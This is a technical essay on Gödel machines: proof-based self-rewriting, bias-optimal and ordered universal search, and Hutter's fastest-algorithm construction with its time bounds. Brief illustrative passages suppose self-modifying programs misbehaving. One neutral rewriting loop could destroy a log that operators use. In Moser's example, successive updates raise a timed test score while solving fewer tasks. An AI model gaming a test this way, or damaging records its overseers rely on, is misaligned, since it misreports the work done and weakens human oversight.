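The right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of every rewrite the searcher might still find, and Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem (Theorem 4.1) depends on this. If the axioms are consistent and the machine can express its utility function formally, a switch it makes after proving the target theorem has higher utility than waiting for a different one.

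At $t_1$ the machine can either run the present switch program or keep searching. The second option covers every switch program the searcher might find later, possibly infinitely many. If waiting for one of them were at least as good as switching now, the inequality in the target theorem would be false. Schmidhuber concludes that a machine with consistent axioms could not then have proved it.

For that last inference to hold, the theorem needs axioms that are true of the machine and its environment, not merely consistent. A consistent system can still prove false statements if one of its axioms is false. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) likewise assumes only consistency when it extends the theorem to a self-improving program of its own design. The extension works because the argument depends only on the proved inequality, not on how the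 machine found the proof.

Theorem 4.1 is easy to prove because the difficult part is proving the target theorem, which has already been done. That proof has to account for rewrites the searcher could still find. Suppose rewrite A would add 10 to the machine's expected utility, and the searcher, if it keeps running, will soon find rewrite B, which would add 30. The machine can have A now and B later if A leaves the searcher in place. But if A deletes the searcher to free up its computing time, the machine gains 10 and misses the 30 from B, so the target theorem for the deletion is false.

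Even when deleting the searcher is worthwhile, the agent has to prove an upper bound on the value of everything the searcher would ever find, which usually requires doing much of the search. A speed-up avoids this problem because the later rewrites remain available. If the old searcher would eventually have found a rewrite B, the faster one should find it too, and sooner. The agent can therefore match the rewrites in one future with those in the other without knowing what they are or how much they are worth.

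The sped-up machine may not match the original exactly. Suppose the searcher gives each proof technique a limited number of steps before moving on to the next. With a faster subroutine, a technique that used to run out of time may now finish, and the machine may adopt a different rewrite first. The agent could argue that this is harmless because any rewrite it adopts must pass the same test, but it would then have to trust the proofs its sped-up searcher finds, and that trust is hard to justify formally.

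In the 2009 version of the paper, Schmidhuber also considers whether a useful first rewrite could lead to destructive ones later. He answers that a proof that the first rewrite is useful already takes into account the later rewrites it makes possible, because the left-hand side of the target theorem covers the machine's whole life after the switch. This part of the proof is hard when the switch program replaces the acceptance gate, since the agent must predict what the new gate will accept. It is much easier for a speed-up that leaves the gate alone.

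### What "globally optimal" means

The theorem only compares switching now with continuing to run the present searcher. It doesn't establish that no better rewrite exists, although the word "optimal" suggests this. Schmidhuber writes that the result holds relative to the machine's limited resources and its initial search strategy.

Suppose a machine has $10^{12}$ steps left, and some rewrite would double its reward, but the searcher would need $10^{15}$ steps to find the proof. The machine gains nothing by waiting for that rewrite, because it will run out of steps first. A rewrite that raises the reward by 1% can therefore be "globally optimal". If a better initial searcher would find the larger improvement within a thousand steps, the same 1% rewrite might fail the test by preventing the larger one. A poor searcher makes the theorem easier to satisfy because it lowers the value of waiting.

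The axioms limit the result in a similar way. If they are too weak to prove that a rewrite is useful, the machine will never adopt it, and the rewrite's value never adds to the value of waiting. Two machines with the same hardware, environment and utility function, but different axioms or searchers, could make different changes to themselves, and both changes could be optimal in the sense of Theorem 4.1.

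### Accepting changes that are only as good

With the relaxed target theorem, which uses ≥ instead of >, Theorem 4.1 shows only that starting the switch program now is at least as good as waiting for another.

The difference matters in the factor-of-two example. The initial problem solver receives a fixed share of the computing time, so the steps saved in the proof searcher go to more searching. This raises the reward only if the extra search leads to a useful rewrite, or to an earlier one. To prove the strict theorem, the agent must show that this has some chance of happening, which may be hard if it knows little about what remains to be found. To prove the relaxed theorem, it only has to show that the extra search does no harm and that making the switch loses nothing overall.

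The agent can also obtain a strict gain by giving the saved steps to the problem solver. Schmidhuber lists changing how time is divided between the problem solver and the searcher among the simplest possible self-modifications. If more computing time makes the problem solver earn more, the agent can prove the strict inequality without predicting what the searcher will find.

A drawback of the relaxed theorem is that it allows endless neutral rewrites. Suppose programs A and B differ only in their variable names. The relaxed theorem can permit both the change from A to B and the change from B to A, so a machine might rewrite itself back and forth between them indefinitely. The strict theorem can't favour both A over B and B over A at any given moment.

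Each switch takes time, and if that time has any value, the loss appears on the left-hand side and the proof fails. But sometimes the time has no value. For example, a machine whose only reward depends on an answer it has already stored could keep rewriting itself until the end of its life without lowering its expected utility. It might still damage something its utility function leaves out, such as a log its operators use.

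A designer could prevent this by using the reward axioms to subtract a little reward for every instruction, if the machine can avoid the penalty by staying idle. A neutral rewrite would then lower utility slightly and no longer satisfy the relaxed theorem. Alternatively, the machine could accept a tie only when the new program is shorter. A program can't keep getting shorter forever, so any unbroken series of neutral rewrites would have to end.

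### When faster code makes things worse

A rewrite can look like a speed-up because it stops doing some of the work. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that illustrates this. The original program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for a test with a time limit, so it scores 0. The next version solves one task quickly, solves eight slowly and fails on one. After five such updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails on the other five, so its score has risen to 5 even though it solves half as many tasks as the original. Every update raises the score, so a gate that uses this test accepts all of them. A speed-up proof would fail at the first update, because the new version no longer gives the same output on every task.

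Speeding up a subroutine isn't worthwhile if the machine rarely uses it. In the last row of the table, doubling the speed would save only 500 steps over a life of $10^{12}$, but making the change would take a million. A speed-up may also not be worthwhile if the subroutine is used heavily now but will soon be obsolete. Suppose the searcher would replace the subroutine in the main example after five million steps anyway. The speed-up would then save half a million steps and still take a million. For such a subroutine, $L$ in the formula has to be how long the subroutine will remain in use, not the machine's whole remaining life.

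Deadlines cause a different problem, because a machine can save time over its whole life and still miss one. Suppose the machine must deliver an answer within 3 million steps, and the old code would finish it in 2.9 million. If the machine first makes the switch in the main example, it will need 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 2,900,000 = 3.61 million steps and miss the deadline. If the answer is valuable enough, it is better to deliver it first and switch afterwards. The target theorem for an immediate switch is then false, even though the machine will run far beyond the break-even point.

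Finishing one piece of work early can also delay another. Engineers call this a timing anomaly, a known problem in real-time systems such as the control software of self-driving cars. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (Zhu, Ren et al., 2026) gives an example with three tasks that share one processor. A sensor task takes a reading every 2 time units. A response task runs once every 6 units and uses the latest reading. An unrelated task also runs once every 6 units and has priority over the response task.

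When every task takes its maximum time, the unrelated task delays the response task until almost the end of each 6-unit period. By then, the sensor task has taken three readings, and the system responds to any event within 8 units. If the unrelated task finishes early the first time it runs, the response task also runs early, before the second reading is available, and doesn't process that reading until its next run. An event just after time 0 then gets its first response at time 12, so the longest reaction time rises from 8 to 12 units.

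Such delays can break guarantees based on worst-case running times. *Eliminating Timing Anomalies in Scheduling Periodic Segmented Self-Suspending Tasks with Release Jitter* (2024) points out that a system can pass an analysis based on the longest possible running times and still miss deadlines when some jobs finish sooner. The problem also occurs on several processors, where the mathematician Ronald Graham observed that shortening one job can increase the time needed to finish all of them.

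*Dependency Graph Approach for Multiprocessor Real-Time Synchronization* (2018) describes three responses to Graham's anomaly: keep to the original schedule even when a job finishes early, reuse the spare time only in ways that can't cause an anomaly, or plan for a safe upper bound on the total time. A self-modifying agent faces similar choices. It can preserve the old behaviour exactly by making the new subroutine wait until the old one would have finished, but it then loses the benefit of the speed-up.

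Zhu and colleagues found a less wasteful solution for their setting. They decide in advance which run of each task will use which reading, so an early finish can't change the flow of data. They prove that this removes the anomalies. In their experiments, it reduced average delays by 11% to 41% compared with another method that removes them.

*A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) gives a general condition that an agent could try to prove about its own software. The condition compares two runs of a system, one with shorter execution times for some tasks. The system is free of anomalies if the run with the shorter times has always made at least as much progress as the other. This is stronger than requiring that run to finish no later, and it would rule out harmful delays inside the machine.

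No condition on the software alone can rule out harmful reactions from the environment. Suppose an agent earns rewards by requesting data from a server that blocks any client making more than 100 requests a minute. The old code makes 90 requests a minute. A version with the same logic that runs twice as fast makes 180, so the server blocks it and the rewards stop. To rule this out, the agent needs an environment axiom about how the server reacts to timing.

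The saved time can also go to code that does harm. A trading program that loses an average of one unit of reward per million steps will lose another 100,000 units if a speed-up gives it $10^{11}$ more steps. A Gödel machine's initial problem solver can be any existing program, so it isn't guaranteed to be good. Before giving the solver more time, the agent has to prove that the extra activity won't lower expected utility.

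### Rewrites that are not speed-ups

The agent can also prove that some rewrites that change its behavior are useful. In Schmidhuber's lever example, pressing a lever earns the highest possible reward, but the initial problem solver, Hutter's AIXI(t,l), is still in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. AIXI(t,l) is a strong and very general method, but its slow set-up can make it easy to prove that switching is useful. Because the reward has a known maximum, the proof can bound the reward from each option separately.

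Suppose each cycle of lever-pressing earns 1, the machine has $10^{12}$ cycles left, and a switch program can start pressing within 5,000 cycles. Switching then earns at least $10^{12} - 5{,}000$. If the machine continues instead, it may complete its set-up or find another switch program that presses the lever. Suppose the machine can prove that neither could lead to any pressing within the next 10,000 cycles. Continuing then earns at most $10^{12} - 10{,}000$, so switching is better by at least 5,000, whatever the searcher might have found.

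The machine can also safely delete its proof searcher in this case, because once it earns the maximum reward in every cycle, no later rewrite can increase its reward. Schmidhuber describes such environments, where a machine maximises its reward "by becoming dumb", as uninteresting. In many cases, though, he expects a machine to keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of its searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs.

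In his supermarket example, it is 8.00 pm, the agent has no food, and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to work out the best route in detail, but it will go hungry if it doesn't leave soon. Using the relaxed target theorem, it can prove that it should change its plan and set off now, unless its existing policy already includes the trip.

The proof must also compare setting off now with planning for longer. If the walk takes 15 minutes, the agent could spend another 10 minutes planning and still arrive in time, perhaps by a better route. Setting off now is at least as good only if the agent can keep planning on the way and won't lose a better route by starting in the wrong direction. For this reason, Schmidhuber's rewrite commits the agent only to getting food and leaves the details of the route and tomorrow's actions for later. He suggests that such limited rewrites will often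 be easier to justify than total ones.

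## What it costs to search for a proof

The machine has to find a speed-up proof before it can use it. Searching for proofs takes computing time, called the search overhead, and checking them takes a little more. The search also slows the machine's ordinary work, because both share one processor.

The slowdown is the easiest of these costs to control. If the proof searcher receives a fraction $\sigma$ of the steps, work that would have taken $n$ steps takes

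$$\frac{n}{1-\sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ this is about $1.11n$, so ordinary work takes about 11% longer, however long the search lasts. A smaller share slows the work less but delays the proof. With a 1% share, ordinary work takes about 1% longer, but the search takes 100 times as long as it would on the whole processor.

Even an enormous proof can be quick to check. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the complete proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, while another took 27 minutes 42 seconds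 on 80. Finding the proof took months of expert-guided work with the AI model Claude, according to a Quanta Magazine account summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Leonid Levin noted in 1973, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, that nobody had proved that finding proofs is harder in general than checking them, and the question is still open. It is closely tied to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November 2026, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, but not of the conjecture itself. Without a general shortcut, a proof searcher has to try many candidates, and its running time depends on how it divides its time among them.

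### Running every program at once

Suppose two programs could solve a problem and nobody knows which is faster. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, suggests running both at half speed and taking the first answer. If one program takes an hour and the other a thousand years, the answer arrives within two hours.

Levin's universal search extends this idea to all programs. It gives each program $p$ of $l(p)$ bits a share $2^{-l(p)}$ of the time. The shares add up to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. A ten-bit program gets 1/1024 of the time, so if it would solve the problem in $t$ steps by itself, the search needs about $1024t$ steps. Levin proved that, for any problem of this type, some search method is as fast as possible up to a constant factor and an added term that grows no faster than a power of the problem's length.

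Most programs print nonsense or never stop, so the search has to test every output. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that the method is therefore effective only when testing is fast. Proofs can be tested quickly. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Solomonoff (2013, first published in 1986) describes theorem proving as the search for a string that makes a proof-checking program return "yes".

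Solomonoff also explains why a search should weigh a candidate's probability against its running time. He imagines a gambling house where every bet has the same prize. Suppose one bet costs $10 and wins with probability 0.5, and another costs $1 and wins with probability 0.2. A gambler who stops after a win spends 10 + 0.5 × 1 = $10.50 on average if he starts with the $10 bet, and 1 + 0.8 × 10 = $9 if he starts with the $1 bet. The best order is by probability of winning per dollar, highest first. In a search, the time needed to generate and test a candidate takes the place of dollars. The searcher doesn't know these times in advance, but it can approximate the best order by giving each candidate a time limit proportional to its probability and repeatedly doubling all the limits.

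### Schmidhuber's search, phase by phase

The Gödel machine's initial proof searcher, which Schmidhuber calls Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), applies this method to proof techniques. The bias is a probability $P(w)$ for each proof technique $w$, based on the designer's initial guess about how promising it is. With $K$ possible instructions, a simple choice is $P(w) = K^{-l(w)}$, where $l(w)$ is now the number of instructions in $w$. If $K$ is 64, a technique of five instructions has probability $64^{-5} = 2^{-30}$.

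The search runs in phases $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ In phase $i$, it goes through every technique with $P(w) \ge 2^{-i}$ and does the following:

1. It runs the technique until the technique halts, makes an error or has used $2^i P(w)$ steps.
2. It erases whatever the technique wrote in its temporary memory and moves on to the next one.

A technique that proves a target theorem can end this routine by calling *check*, the instruction that starts the switch. The table shows the step limits for three high-probability techniques.

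| Phase | Technique A, $P = 1/2$ | Technique B, $P = 1/4$ | Technique C, $P = 1/8$ | Limit for all techniques together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 512 |
| 10 | 512 | 256 | 128 | 1,024 |

If only technique C leads to a proof, and it needs 100 steps, the search succeeds in phase 10. Every technique restarts in each phase, so the search repeats a lot of work. But the limits double each time, so all the earlier phases together take no longer than the last one could. These step counts leave out erasing, which takes at most about as long as running, so including it could double them.

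BIOPS searches through programs because a short program can write a long proof. A searcher that lists all proofs in order of length needs time exponential in the length of the proof it seeks. If a proof repeats one argument for each of 1,000 memory cells, such a searcher reaches it only after trying an astronomical number of shorter proofs. A proof technique can produce the same proof with a loop of a few instructions, and the technique's probability depends on the length of its code, not on the length of the proof.

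### Theorem 5.1 and its constant

Schmidhuber's Theorem 5.1 concerns a family of proof tasks, each with a difficulty $k$. Suppose some technique $w$ produces the proof for difficulty $k$ in at most $f(k)$ steps, whenever it starts. Then BIOPS needs at most a constant times $f(k)$ steps. The proof takes three steps:

1. Technique $w$ succeeds, at the latest, in the first phase $n$ that allows it enough time, which means that $2^n P(w) \ge f(k)$.
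2. The phase before did not allow enough time, so $2^{n-1}P(w) < f(k)$. It follows that $2^n < 2f(k)/P(w)$.
3. Phases 1 to $n$ together take at most $2 + 4 + \ldots + 2^n$ steps. This is less than $2^{n+1}$, and therefore less than $4f(k)/P(w)$.

The constant is $1/P(w)$ up to a small factor. Schmidhuber's proof leaves that factor out. Solomonoff gives it as 2, but this argument yields 2 only when $f(k)/P(w)$ is exactly a power of two. The condition "whenever it starts" is necessary because a technique that works only if it starts at cycle 5,000 may get a long enough run starting at another cycle and fail.

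The constant does not grow with the difficulty of the task, but it can be enormous. Take a technique with probability $2^{-30}$ that needs a million steps. It is allowed one step in phase 30, and the allowance doubles with each phase, so it first has enough in phase 50, when it is allowed 1,048,576 steps. By the end of that phase, the search has taken at most $2^{51}$ steps, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. On a processor that executes a billion steps per second, the technique alone would take a thousandth of a second, but the search could take up to 26 days. With a 10% share of the processor, the search could take up to 260 days. If the technique's probability were $2^{-50}$, the search could take 75,000 years even with the whole processor.

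The theorem guarantees very little for a single proof. There is always a technique that writes out the proof line by line, but its probability shrinks exponentially with the proof's length. The theorem becomes useful when one short technique handles many tasks, including hard ones, because $1/P(w)$ then stays the same while $f(k)$ grows.

### The best use of a given guess

For a given set of probabilities, BIOPS is close to the best possible search in a sense that Schmidhuber calls bias-optimality. Let $t(p)$ be the time needed to create and test a candidate solution $p$. A searcher is $n$-bias-optimal if, for every total search time $T$, it solves every problem that has a solution with

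$$t(p) \le \frac{P(p)\,T}{n}$$

A searcher with $n = 1$ is bias-optimal. It solves a problem within 1,000 seconds if some solution has probability 1/1000 and takes one second to test. An 8-bias-optimal searcher might need 8,000 seconds.

The definition takes the probabilities as given. A bias-optimal searcher that starts with poor probabilities can be a billion times slower than one that starts with good ones. Solomonoff shows that this kind of search is within a factor of 2 of the fastest possible method, but only if the probabilities already include all the searcher's information about solving the problem. Much of the difficulty is then in choosing the probabilities. In the 2004 journal version of *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber describes bias-optimality as a restricted notion that may not suit every situation.

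### Reusing earlier successes

BIOPS as described so far learns nothing from the proofs it finds. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, is Schmidhuber's extension of universal search to a sequence of tasks. When it solves a task, it freezes the successful program, so that later programs can read, copy or call it but not change it. It then divides its time for the next task equally:

- One half goes to the most recent successful program and its possible continuations.
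- The other half goes to fresh programs, which may still use any of the frozen ones.

A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, which lets OOPS search for better ways of searching. A Gödel machine can use OOPS for its second and later target theorems if its first rewrite left the proof searcher intact. The frozen programs are then the proof techniques that have already worked.

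In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber calculates that OOPS is 8-bias-optimal. He allows a factor of 2 each for splitting the time into halves, doubling the time limit, and restoring memory after each test. So even if the earlier solutions are useless, the search takes at most eight times as long as a bias-optimal one. By the stricter count in the proof above, doubling the limit can slow the search by a factor of 4, which would make the total 16. On real hardware, he expects a slowdown by a factor of less than 100.

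He tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ discs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is more than a billion for 30 discs. A short recursive program can generate the moves for any $n$, so a search through programs is much more likely to succeed than a search through sequences of moves.

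Without training, OOPS failed to solve the puzzle for more than three discs within a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then started it on an easier series of tasks, writing $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos for every $n$ up to 30. For the first five tasks it kept extending a clumsy program. At $n = 6$ it found a short recursive program that also solved the rest of the series, which took about 0.3 days in total. Roughly three days into the run, OOPS found a ten-instruction program that solved the puzzle for up to three discs and turned out to work for any number. The whole run of 60 tasks took four days and about 679 billion steps, during which OOPS tested 94 billion beginnings of programs.

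The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier program, but do not call that program. The other seven steps need several of these instructions. Alone, the seven steps would have had a probability of $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$, while the complete program, though longer, had a probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$. Schmidhuber estimates that the training made the search about 1,000 times faster, so that it took days instead of years.

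This result also depended on Schmidhuber, who selected the training tasks and raised the initial probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. He warns that a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone. The experiment involved no proofs, because OOPS could test a program by running it on the puzzle.

### What the bounds do not promise

All these bounds assume that some technique would find a proof. If no proof exists, the search never ends. *On Optimal Inverters*, a survey of Levin's result, notes that his method likewise does not halt on a problem without a solution. A machine that reserves 10% of its steps for such a search loses them for as long as it runs, unless it finds a reason to stop searching.

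Even if a proof exists, the machine may run out of steps before finding it. The machine in the speed-up example had $10^{12}$ steps left. If the searcher used all of them, it would complete phase 38. A technique that needs a million steps would have finished by then only if its probability were at least $2^{-18}$, which allows at most three instructions in a language of 64. The technique with probability $2^{-30}$ would have had only 256 steps in its longest run.

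Faster hardware helps little, because each additional bit of program length doubles the search time. Schmidhuber considers a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limits of computation. Within a minute, it might find a 200-bit program that takes $10^{20}$ steps to run, but he expects that a 300-bit program would remain out of reach for centuries. He puts the typical constant factor for universal search far above $10^{1000}$. *Algorithmic Information Theory* points out that Hutter's related algorithm removes this factor only by adding an even larger constant.

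Finding a useful rewrite in time still doesn't guarantee that the search was worthwhile. Suppose a machine's reward is proportional to the number of steps its problem solver receives, and the searcher takes 10% of the steps throughout. Halfway through the machine's life, the searcher finds a rewrite that raises the reward per step by 10%. Relative to a machine that never searches, the total reward is

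$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 1.1 \times 0.5 = 0.945$$

The machine has therefore lost 5.5%, even though it correctly proved that the rewrite was an improvement. The rewrite would have had to raise the reward per step by more than 22% to make up for the time spent searching. The target theorem cannot prevent this loss, because it does not take into account search time that has already passed. The designer has to decide how much time to allow for searching before anyone knows what the search will find.

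### Making the searcher itself faster

The constant in Theorem 5.1 applies only to the original searcher, so the machine can reduce it by rewriting the searcher. Each phase takes up to twice as long as the one before, so doubling the searcher's speed lets it complete about one more phase in the same time. Speeding up a single subroutine helps less. If the searcher spends 20% of its time in a subroutine and the machine doubles that subroutine's speed, the search in the main example falls from about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ steps to $2.0 \times 10^{15}$.

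Changing the probabilities can achieve much more. If a rewrite raises the probability of the right technique from $2^{-30}$ to $2^{-12}$, the search becomes about 260,000 times faster. Schmidhuber also suggests that the machine could add proved theorems to its axioms so that later techniques would not need to derive them again.

Raising some probabilities means lowering others, so a bad change could hide the technique the machine needs. The machine can limit this risk by averaging the old probabilities $P$ with the new ones $Q$:

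$$P'(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}P(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}Q(w)$$

Every technique then keeps at least half its old probability, so the bound on the time needed to reach it at most doubles. This limits the possible loss, but to prove that the change is worthwhile, the machine also needs axioms or observations that indicate which techniques are likely to succeed.

The original searcher must also find this first improvement, at its original speed. Suppose the technique that proves the value of the new probabilities has probability $2^{-18}$ and needs 16,000 steps. The searcher reaches it in phase 32, after at most $2^{33}$ (about 9 billion) steps. With the new probabilities, the million-step technique has probability $2^{-12}$, so a fresh search also reaches it in phase 32. Together, the two searches take at most 17 billion steps instead of $2 \times 10^{15}$. Even if erasing doubles this and the searcher gets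 only 10% of the processor, the machine finds both proofs within about $3.4 \times 10^{11}$ steps, roughly a third of its remaining life.

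## Choosing the program with the best proven time bound

A year before the first Gödel machine paper, Marcus Hutter published another way to speed up a program using proofs. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* takes any program and looks for faster ones that provably give the same outputs. It ranks them by proven upper bounds on their running times and doesn't need to know their actual running times. Schmidhuber calls the method HSEARCH.

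Unlike universal search, Hutter's algorithm doesn't need answers that are quick to check, because it proves in advance that a program's outputs are right.

### Three processes on one processor

Let $p^*$ be the given program and $x$ its input. The algorithm looks for pairs $(p, t_p)$, where $p$ is a program and $t_p$ is a second, usually much quicker program that computes an upper bound on $p$'s running time. For a program that sorts $n$ items, for example, $t_p$ might read off $n$ and return $3n^2$. Three processes run side by side:

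- **Process A** gets 10% of the computing time and goes through all proofs in order of length. If a proof ends with the statement that $p$ gives the same output as $p^*$ on every input and never takes longer than $t_p$ allows, A adds the pair to a list.
- **Process B** gets another 10% and computes $t_p(x)$, the bound for the actual input, for every pair on the list. It works on all of them in parallel and gives each pair a share $2^{-l(p)-l(t_p)}$ of its time, where $l$ is the length in bits. When it obtains a bound lower than the best so far, it records the new bound and program.
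- **Process C** gets the remaining 80% and runs the program with the best recorded bound, in rounds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. Each round starts the program afresh. When the program halts, C prints the result and stops all three processes.

At the start the list is empty, the best bound is infinite, and C runs $p^*$ itself. If A never finds anything, the algorithm still prints the right answer, within five times the normal running time of $p^*$.

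### Where the guarantee comes from

Hutter's Theorem 1 holds for every program $p$ that has a suitable proof, whether or not anyone knows the program or the proof in advance:

$$time(x) \;\le\; 5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot time_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here $time_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to compute the bound. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on $p$ but not on the input. The derivation follows $p$ through the three processes:

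1. Suppose the proof for $p$ is $l$ bits long. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ strings of at most that length, and checking each takes on the order of $l^2$ steps. Since A has a tenth of the processor, it adds the pair to the list by time $T_A = 10 \cdot 2^{l+1} \cdot O(l^2)$.
2. B then has to compute $t_p(x)$ with its small share of the time, which takes at most $10 \cdot time_{t_p}(x) \cdot 2^{l(p)+l(t_p)}$. Adding this to $T_A$ gives $T_B$, the latest time at which B finishes.
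3. At time $T_B$, C is in a round of some length $k_0$. Its earlier rounds took about $k_0$ steps altogether, so $k_0$ is at most about $0.8\,T_B$. If C finishes in this round or the next, all its rounds add up to at most $4k_0$ steps, which takes at most $4T_B$.
4. If C needs longer, it finishes at the latest in the first round that is longer than the best bound, which by now is no more than $t_p(x)$. That round has at most $2t_p(x)$ steps, and all the rounds together have at most $4t_p(x)$. With 80% of the processor, they take at most $5t_p(x)$.

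The total is therefore never more than $4T_B + 5t_p(x)$. Multiplying out $4T_B$ gives the two constants:

$$d_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l(p)+l(t_p)}, \qquad c_p = 40 \cdot 2^{\,l+1} \cdot O(l^2)$$

The additive constant is enormous even for a short proof. A proof of 1,000 bits is about as long as 125 characters of ordinary text, far shorter than most real correctness proofs. If checking each candidate took a single step, the constant for this proof would be $40 \cdot 2^{1001}$, or about $8.6 \times 10^{302}$. With $l^2$ steps per candidate, $c_p$ is about $10^{309}$. A more careful analysis would not lower it much, because process A must go through all the shorter strings first, and there are about $10^{301}$ of them.

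On any input that $p^*$ can handle in a feasible time, C will therefore almost always finish running $p^*$ before A finds anything useful, so the algorithm will just take longer than running $p^*$ directly.

The constant $d_p$ matters less when the bound is quick to compute. For a 100-bit program with a 50-bit bound, $d_p$ is about $6 \times 10^{46}$, but it multiplies only the time spent computing the bound, which usually grows much more slowly than the running time. Some programs have no good bound that is quick to compute. Hutter's example is programs for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. For these, $t_p$ can run $p$ and count its steps. Computing the bound then takes as long as running the program, and the guarantee weakens to $(5 + d_p)$ times the true running time, plus $c_p$.

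The same construction can start from the shortest program that is provably equivalent to $p^*$, however slow it is. The combined program is only a fixed number of bits longer than that shortest program and has the same kind of time guarantee. Longer programs can therefore save at most a constant factor and a fixed number of steps, as long as their time bounds are quick to compute. *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (Hutter, 2000) described the combined program as provably equivalent to the original, but the 2002 paper corrects this, because the algorithm's own proof system cannot prove the equivalence.

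### Matrix multiplication

Hutter's example is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices. The schoolbook method uses $n^2(2n-1)$ arithmetic operations, so $2n^3$ is a valid bound. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs at most $c \cdot n^{2.81}$ operations, for some constant $c$. Computing this bound takes only on the order of $(\log n)^2$ steps. If $p^*$ is the schoolbook method, Hutter's algorithm therefore takes at most about $5c \cdot n^{2.81}$ steps on very large matrices, even though nobody has given it Strassen's method.

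The guarantee also covers methods that nobody has discovered yet. In 2002, Hutter could not rule out a method that needed only $d \cdot n^2 \log n$ steps for some constant $d$. If such a method existed and had a proof, his algorithm would match its running time to within a factor of 5 and an additive constant.

Mathematicians and AI systems have since found much faster methods. According to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), the lowest proven exponent had fallen from 2.81 to 2.371177 before OpenAI proved a bound of 9/4 in October 2026. OpenAI's proof did not construct the algorithms, but *Polynomial Packings* gives an explicit one. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bound holds over every field, including the two-element field that Hutter suggests for his example.

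In November 2026, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. This rules out Hutter's hypothetical $n^2 \log n$ method, at least among methods that use only arithmetic on the matrix entries. A copy of Hutter's algorithm started in 2002 with the schoolbook method would already have had a running time that grows about as slowly as the new method's, provided that its axioms can prove the new method correct.

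But none of this would have been visible in practice. Suppose the proof for the new method took only 1,000 bits. The schoolbook method needs $10^{303}$ steps only when the matrices have about $10^{101}$ rows, and on anything smaller it finishes before the guarantee offers any improvement.

### Repeated calls and smaller factors

An agent usually calls a subroutine many times. Process A doesn't use the input, so it can save its state at the end of one call and resume from there in the next. The search for a given proof then happens only once, and Hutter notes that the additive constant applies only to the first call. If the early calls are short, the search is spread over many of them. The other constant, $d_p$, applies to every call, because B has to compute the bounds for each new input.

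Performing the constant number of steps just once helps only if they can be completed at all. Spreading $10^{303}$ steps over a billion calls still leaves $10^{294}$ steps per call.

Hutter also describes a version for programs that receive a stream of inputs and produce a stream of outputs, as an agent does. Process A continues as before. Process B restarts after 1 step, 2 steps, 4 steps, 8 steps and so on to take account of new inputs, and process C keeps a copy of both streams so it can replay them for each new program. The guarantee still holds, with a slightly larger $d_p$.

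Published accounts differ on the factor of 5. In the 2002 paper, Hutter explains that giving C a larger share of the processor reduces the factor to $4 + \varepsilon$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$, while $d_p$ and $c_p$ grow in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. He adds that he could not reduce it further. But Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, gives a factor below $1 + \varepsilon$ and attributes it to a 2002 personal communication from Hutter. He repeats this figure in *Gödel Machines*, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, and *POWERPLAY* (2011).

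The lower figure appears to be right, although it needs a different process C. The factor of 4 comes from repeating earlier rounds and counting the last round in full. Since C stops as soon as the program halts, a tighter count gives 3, or 3.75 instead of 5 when C has 80% of the processor. To reduce the factor to 1, C must keep running the current program instead of restarting programs, and switch only when a new program's whole time bound is smaller than what remains of the current program's bound. With this change, C needs at most $t_p(x)$ more steps once B has computed $t_p(x)$. If C has 99% of the processor, the factor is about 1.01. This assumes, as Hutter's analysis does, that switching between programs takes no time.

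### How the ranking can be wrong

The program with the lowest proven bound is not always the fastest. Suppose that, on some input, program P takes 1,000 steps and its best proven bound is 1,000,000, while program Q takes 50,000 steps and its best proven bound is 60,000. Once B has computed both bounds, C runs Q, although P is 50 times as fast.

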